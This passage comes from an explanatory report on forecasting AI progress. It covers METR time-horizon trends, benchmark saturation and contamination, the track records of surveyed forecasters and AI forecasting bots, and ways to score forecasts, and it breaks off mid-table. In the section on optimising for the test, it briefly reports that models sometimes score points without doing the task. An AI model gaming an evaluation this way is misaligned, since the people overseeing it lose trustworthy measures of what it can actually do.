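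The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, though ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data. Those people would finish sooner than a typical expert, so the long tasks would look too short and the measured trend would be too slow.

### The speed-up after 2024

The table of doubling times suggests that progress sped up, but shorter periods contain fewer models, so a few good releases can make the trend look steep. Epoch AI therefore tested whether a faster trend would have predicted later models better. It took four measures of capability and fitted eight curves to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one more data point and repeated.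 It judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the next six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A pair of straight lines fit all three best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

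The fourth measure, from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The analysis is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 than before, at least in programming and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence for any particular level of capability in 2028, because curves that are nearly identical over the existing data diverge widely within a few years.

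Part of the apparent speed-up could come from measuring task difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed METR's results without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which would exaggerate progress in that period.

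The easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed, because all of that growth was above it. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. It doubled about every 113 days, much faster than the old trend of every 196 days. Two models with wide error ranges are weak evidence by themselves, but the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 is almost the same.

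This was hard to see in early 2025, when Todd made the other mistake he identified. He did not know whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its older pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Cotra reached a forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 in a similar way. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that somewhat because the recent trend might be faster. A four-month doubling time from the five-hour horizon METR had measured for the best model at the time would have given 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile.

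A forecast that averages the two growth rates in the earlier example moves further from both trends over time. Starting from 3 hours, it gives about 15 hours after one year and 79 after two, compared with 24 and 192 on the fast trend. A better forecast would state both paths and give each a probability, such as 60% for the fast one. Readers can then see that the middle figure lies on neither trend, and the forecaster can adjust the probabilities as new models arrive.

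Relying on the newest trend would also have been risky. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but by far less than he had thought possible.

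### How a trend can mislead

**Saturation.** A test stops being informative when the best models can do nearly all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Saturation can make progress appear to slow, because successive models' raw scores bunch near the top. In METR's data, it produced very wide error ranges, like the one around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra noted that this model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take over eight hours, which left few tasks hard enough to show its limits. Adding harder tasks helps. When METR did so in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

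**Contamination** occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers instead of working them out. Signs of it include a higher score on old, public questions than on equally hard questions written after the model's training ended, and a sudden jump on a public test that does not appear on private ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend using question sets that developers never see and tests that add new questions every month.

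**Optimising for the test.** Developers can also raise a score by training models on tasks that resemble the test, without using its questions. The score then rises faster than scores on related tests that developers are not targeting, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up with the other measures. Models sometimes find ways to score points without doing the task, and METR's January revision changed or removed some tasks that made this easy. Such cases can look like ordinary successes in a table of scores, so somebody has to read what the model did.

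**Benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work.** Computers can check the answers to most benchmark tasks, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train models. Much ordinary work can't be checked this way. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, models improved at this task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

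This problem shows up as a gap between test results and workplace results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organization expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% time horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's of about 9 minutes, and the gap had roughly tripled since June. Naam extrapolated the METR estimates from Epoch AI's index rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which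 would hold down the internal figures. But even if the ratios are several times too high, a large gap would remain.

**Changes in the inputs.** When developers change how they build models or how much they spend, the slope of a trend can change at around the same time, as it did with reasoning models in 2024. These models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by moving another 9% across, but one that already uses half can at most double it without increasing the total budget.

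The roughly tenfold annual growth that the post described was continuing in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. AI now helps with AI research, which may be offsetting the slowdown, and METR found that Anthropic's benchmark progress sped up 1.9-fold after October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A trend line represents only progress that continues at its current rate, but Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow because of shortages of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically.

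### Choosing between series

Forecasters most often extend four kinds of series, and each fails in its own way.

| Series | What it measures | Recent trend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An input to AI development | Fourfold to sixfold growth a year since 2010 | More compute does not guarantee new abilities |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks | Two to three times faster among reasoning models | A point has no meaning outside the index |
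| Time horizon | Length of tasks that AI can complete | Tenfold growth a year | Few long tasks have measured human times, and the tasks are cleaner than most work |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Prices and competition affect it as well as ability |

Compute is the steadiest series and is useful for forecasting demand for electricity and chips, but it is a poor guide to which jobs AI will be able to do. The Epoch index stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. The type of model behind such an index estimates each test question's difficulty along with each AI's ability, so harder questions can replace easy ones as those saturate. But the index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that no measure of AI ability has steps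 of equal size the way a thermometer does. If that is right, "twice as fast" always means twice as fast on a particular scale, and a forecaster should name the scale.

Revenue is the only one of the four that depends directly on whether people find AI useful, so contamination can't inflate it. But its trend is not necessarily easier to extend. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he thinks this may be the only one of his forecasts that was too high.

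The best protection against being misled by one series is to use a second with different weaknesses. If time horizons and revenue both grow faster than their baselines, saturation or test-specific training is unlikely to be the reason. The agency from the earlier example, which wants to know when agents will complete month-long software projects, could combine METR's trend with workplace data.

Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and a month of work is 160 hours. The horizon must then double twice to reach a month. That would happen in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in early 2028 if each takes seven. Those dates are for tasks like METR's. If the horizon for ordinary projects is 33 times shorter, which is Naam's ratio, it must double about five more times, and the dates become roughly the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. This adjustment is crude because Naam's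 ratio is for 80% success and has been growing.

On ordinary work, the fast trend meets the agency's end-of-2029 deadline about a year early, and the slow trend misses it by about a year. The agency's 90% probability therefore looks too high unless the agency has good reason to expect the fast trend to continue, or its twenty projects are much tidier than the work OpenAI's staff give to AI.

One argument for a faster path is that agents could divide large projects among themselves. Cotra pointed out that month-long projects are easier to divide than hour-long tasks, and that many large software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others, and the measured horizon would stop being a useful limit. Cotra doubted this would fully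 work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

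## Whom to ask, and how their past forecasts fared

Nobody has a trend line for how well AI agents can divide up a six-month project and manage each other's work, so the agency will have to ask for someone's judgement. It can choose from at least six kinds of source, which tend to make different errors.

| Source | Who makes the forecast | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys | Hundreds or thousands of people who have published AI papers | Few have studied forecasting, and the wording of a question can change their answers by decades |
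| Expert panels | A few hundred specialists who answer new questions regularly | Members follow the same news and start from the same figures |
| Superforecasters | People with proven records, mostly on geopolitical questions | They expect the status quo to continue, which is usually right but has often been wrong for AI |
| Prediction markets and platforms | Traders, or registered users whose forecasts a website combines | They cover few AI questions, and some users exploit loopholes in the rules |
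| Company leaders | People who have seen unreleased models | They gain from high expectations |
| AI forecasting systems | Language models that search for news and then give probabilities | They lean heavily on market prices |

Since 2022, almost all of these sources have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while company leaders have tended to expect too much too soon. Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been wrong in both directions, so the agency can't correct every forecast by assuming that change will come faster than predicted.

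### Researchers' dates

The people who build AI are the obvious people to ask, and at first they did well. In 2016 Katja Grace asked leading AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and 352 of them replied. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and their median date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

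Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, mostly of different researchers, and this time their forecasts were far too late. Nine milestones arrived before their median forecast date, and none arrived on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five of the milestones, which the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away. They also expected AI to master poker in 2027, although AI had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019.

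Alexander suspects that respondents judge how hard a task sounds and turn that into a number of years. Someone who always says "about six years" will look prescient if the task takes six years, but foolish if they give the same answer just before it happens. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later. That is halfway between no movement, which is what should have happened without new evidence, and the six years it would have moved if the researchers had repeated the same number of years.

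Respondents to the 2022 survey were no better at predicting the order of milestones. The correlation between how soon they expected AI to reach a milestone and whether it had done so was only 0.1 to 0.2. These results give little support for the idea that experts who get the dates wrong still know the order.

Much older forecasts erred the other way, expecting human-level AI too soon. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 past predictions of when AI would match humans, and Sarma and colleagues cite their work as evidence that forecasters tend to place that date 15 to 25 years ahead. Anyone who predicted this in 1970 had been proved wrong by 1995. The researchers' 2023 median of 2047 was 24 years away, which fits the pattern, and Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the recent shift reflects real evidence.

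The earlier surveys suggest that it does. The 2016 median was 2061, so the date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. If respondents had always named a date the same number of years away, the median would have moved later. Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave very similar answers, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the drop. The exact year still deserves little trust. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that it depends partly on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

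Researchers' largest miss was about mathematics, a field close to their own. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

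Other groups did better, but not well. In late summer 2025, the experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd's estimate for 2027 was 7%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters were still giving only a 5% chance for 2026 that summer. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the advance in mathematics.

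### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison between groups, because people answer the same questions at the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

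| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

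The experts' lead might reflect optimism about technology more than knowledge of AI. Different experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did on two climate technologies, and that made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

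On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual forecaster was less accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

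Forecasts in a later survey fared much better. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the outcomes.

| Question | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
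|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
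| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of this accuracy came from news that broke while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The respondents also forecast only one year ahead, while the 2022 tournament's AI questions ran for two or three years. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from asking people who follow AI closely.

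The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench, arguing that developers compete on this test and that scores climb quickly once a model is past the easy problems. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. The respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

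Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The agency therefore can't pick its advisers by asking when they expect AGI. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores are poor evidence of how well AI can do real work.

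### Asking the same panel repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to track how the same people's forecasts change. Its second round collected answers from 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts in the first three rounds. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Within each profession, though, people disagreed a lot. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

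Many of LEAP's questions won't resolve until 2030 or 2040, but in the early results, as in the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The test had only 15 problems, so the percentages make the miss look worse than it was. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, and the earlier models had solved three between them.

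In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two.

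These results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also shows that superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on two questions. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but anyone who still moves superforecasters' dates earlier to correct for this would be adjusting in the wrong direction on both questions.

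LEAP's published figures need careful reading. Its first report presented a forecast of how panel members would vote in 2030 as a probability of rapid AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake, which has since been corrected.

Todd compared these groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who belongs to LEAP, also assessed five formal forecasts of his own. Three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. The comparison is one person's reading of a modest number of forecasts, all from a period when progress sped up. After a slowdown, the groups that now seem too cautious could rank higher.

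### Money, jobs and public opinion

The AI Digest respondents were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. This was partly because the survey gave combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they were extending growth of two to three times a year. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so a current figure would have closed less than a third of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew faster than they assumed, by about 4.8-fold.

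Superforecasters made a similar mistake in LEAP. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. The panel also underestimated AI use at work, though by less. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, but it barely rose. Some thought job losses and safety fears would bring the subject to everyone's attention within a year.

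Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. It is easier to correctly predict no change than a rapid rise, and the caution that led superforecasters to underestimate progress on benchmarks helped them here. Still, a government that had heard only from people who were right about benchmarks might have spent 2025 preparing for mass unemployment.

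Forecasts of danger were harder to judge, because the outcome depended on OpenAI's assessment of itself. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so that question could not be settled. Respondents had underestimated how much models would help non-experts with biology.

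### Company leaders and markets

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, such as how well the next model is doing in training. But they also have to raise money and recruit staff, which gives them a reason to predict fast progress. Todd suggests treating what they predict for six months from now as likely to happen in six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a much harsher verdict, finding that only one of five settled predictions came true. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's about 90% of code. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The list is short, hand-picked and anonymous, and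 it isn't limited to company leaders. Its verdict also differs from Todd's partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as slightly optimistic.

In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI in about 22 months. Todd's correction would turn that into a range from early 2027 to the autumn of 2030, which is too wide to settle a hiring date, and a rule that fits six-month claims may not fit longer ones. Still, the correction suggests that leaders' forecasts are more useful for learning what will happen next than exactly when.

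Prediction markets have a better general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. The platforms' probabilities mostly matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, though some highly consequential areas showed a consistent bias. AI seems to be one of the harder subjects. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that gives more weight to users with good records. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points over all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The smaller margin may just mean that those AI questions were more difficult.

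Policymakers need to know what would happen if a government adopted some policy, but prediction markets carry few such questions because the operator has to refund everyone when the condition isn't met. Where such a question exists, the answer can mislead. For example, market prices might imply that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins an election, because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already failing.

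### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer almost any question in minutes, so it would be very useful to a small agency if it were as accurate. The main evidence that AI might be as accurate comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are about published data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and platforms.

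In October 2025 superforecasters were ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-value was around 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the Institute says only that parity is likely.

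Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected mainly to the human side of the comparison in its reply, *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had last answered in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely revising their forecasts. AI systems now answer different questions, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their forecasts with the superforecasters'. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

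The company also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, and it cited market-based trackers among its main sources. Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI system at one point put it below 90%.

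Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about old human forecasts is fair. Metaculus runs a contest without that problem, in which ten professional forecasters and ten leading bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer, a gap that could easily be luck. The professionals' large lead in earlier contests, which Good Judgment had cited, has gone.

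The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest in August.

AI systems have therefore roughly caught up on questions that resolve within months, even if some of their accuracy comes from market prices. The LEAP panel had expected this to take longer. In early 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench was 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033, though beating superforecasters is harder than matching them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI and that winning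 would mean little.

This doesn't mean AI systems are good at forecasting AI. They gave the same 5% estimate as the top human forecasters for a Millennium problem in 2026. They may also have learned the same habits, since Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In a test about a year ago, AI systems were significantly worse on "what if" questions, the kind policymakers most often ask.

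### Weighting and combining the answers

The agency should start with a trend, because neither individual forecasters nor median forecasts beat trend extrapolation in the 2022 tournament. It can then ask forecasters why they expect the future to depart from the trend, and by how much. It can check an answer such as "developers will run out of tasks to train on". Without such a reason, a forecast well below the trend may reflect only a feeling that the trend can't continue.

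Several good forecasters are better than one, but adding more people does not always help. In spring 2026 the best Metaculus bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. By the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten, because the weak forecasters had cancelled the benefit of averaging. A reasonable rule is to choose people by their records and take the median of perhaps five to ten people's forecasts, though the evidence for that number comes from bots.

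The agency should judge forecasters by their records on similar questions. For next year's benchmark scores, it should listen most to people who follow AI closely and have made such forecasts before. For employment, it should give at least as much weight to the broader panels that expected little change. For risks over many decades, past records help little. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

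Discussion helps with some questions. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently outperformed individuals. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued about existential risks for four months, and neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their own view when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The agency will probably get more from discussing next year's test results than from discussing 2050.

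Agreement is easy to overvalue. Suppose that n sources are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six sources count as six independent ones if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is zero, but as only about 1.7 if ρ is 0.5. At 0.5, even a hundred sources would count as slightly less than two. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of AI, but it can't be small when experts, superforecasters and the public all miss in the same direction. The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey had all seen the same outdated revenue figure, so asking another thousand would not have corrected it.

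Shared data can even determine the combined forecast. Suppose the agency collects five probabilities for its claim about month-long projects: 80% from a trend, 75% from software engineers who manage AI agents, 50% from a prediction market, 52% from superforecasters and 51% from an AI system. The median is 52%. Then the agency learns that the superforecasters and the AI system both started from the market price. If it counts those two and the market as a single forecast of 51%, the median rises to 75%.

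That jump shows that the real disagreement is between the market and the people who work with agents every day, and the agency should find out what information is behind each estimate. The 75% figure may still be wrong, since one answer can swing a median of three. It helps to ask every forecaster what they read before answering and, where possible, to collect their estimates before showing them anyone else's.

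Finally, the agency has to decide whether to correct for the underestimates since 2022. Some correction is sensible for capability forecasts that assume the status quo or a return to the slower trend before 2024. The agency should not correct a forecast that already uses the faster trend, because that would count the same evidence twice. Overcorrecting is a risk, since people who expected SWE-bench scores to keep rising rapidly had good arguments but still forecast too high. For jobs and public opinion, the record gives no reason to adjust forecasts toward faster change.

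## Scoring a forecast of direction

The agency has to measure past underestimates before it can correct for them, and counting right and wrong calls is a poor way to do that. Most AI series rise in most years. If nine in ten rise, someone who always answers "up" will be right about nine times in ten, and has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of a perfect record on ten unrelated series. All five benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey rose, as did AI revenue and, very slightly, the share of Americans who call technology the country's main problem. Someone who knew little about AI could have gotten all seven directions right by answering "up" each time.

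Some predictions are even safer, such as the one in *AI 2027* that a company would train its models to follow a written specification of how to behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that this was already true when they published the scenario, and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one".

### Scoring against a baseline

A forecast deserves credit only for coming closer to the truth than a simple rule would have come. One way to measure this is

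skill = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The error can be the gap between two values or, for probabilities, a Brier score. If nine in ten series rise, giving each a 90% chance of rising results in a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.08 does much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but has a skill of only 0.11 against the 90% baseline.

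The baseline also needs the right starting value. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, was 55% when the 2025 survey opened and 71.7% once OpenAI had announced o3. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, an error of 7.1 points. A no-change baseline starting at 55% would have been off by 25.9 points, which gives the forecast a skill of 73%. Starting at 71.7%, the baseline would have been off by 9.2 points, and the skill drops to 23%. A baseline that extends the past trend is usually harder to beat than one that assumes no change, and it is fairer for a series that has been rising for years.

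The agency could score its claim about time horizons in five steps. Suppose METR's 80% horizon is 3 hours at the end of 2026 and 24 hours at the end of 2028.

1. Fix the data source in advance, including which version of a figure counts. Epoch AI raised the 2025 outcome for OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.
2. Score the sign. The horizon rose, as nearly everyone expected, so this earns almost nothing.
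3. Score the speed against the baseline. An eightfold rise is three doublings, and doubling every seven months would have produced 3.43. Progress ran at about 0.87 of the baseline's pace, so the claim that it would be faster is false.
4. Score the stated probability. The agency gave the claim 85%, which earns a Brier score of 0.72.
5. List the errors on all the claims, with their signs, and look for a consistent lean.

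The fifth step is probably the most useful for the next forecast. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but she reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue. An average over all the questions would have hidden this, because the two errors partly cancel. Some of the AI Futures Project's staff also took part. The project reports that Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had their worst results relative to other forecasters on RE-Bench, and Jonas Vollmer had his on SWE-bench Verified. All three had expected faster progress than occurred. Results from three people on two benchmarks are weak evidence of a tendency to overestimate progress, but this is the kind of pattern to look for.

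### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attaches dates and numbers to many quantities, so a grader can ask how fast reality is moving through the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer with a pace multiplier:

pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed / time reality took

If the scenario predicted that a change would take six months and it took nine, the multiplier is 0.67. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 2 means it is twice as fast as predicted. When a milestone hasn't been reached yet, a grader can find the date on which the scenario predicted today's value and compare it with today's date.

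In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions about 2025 and estimated that overall progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In a later note, they put the figure at about 75%, using data up to July.

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
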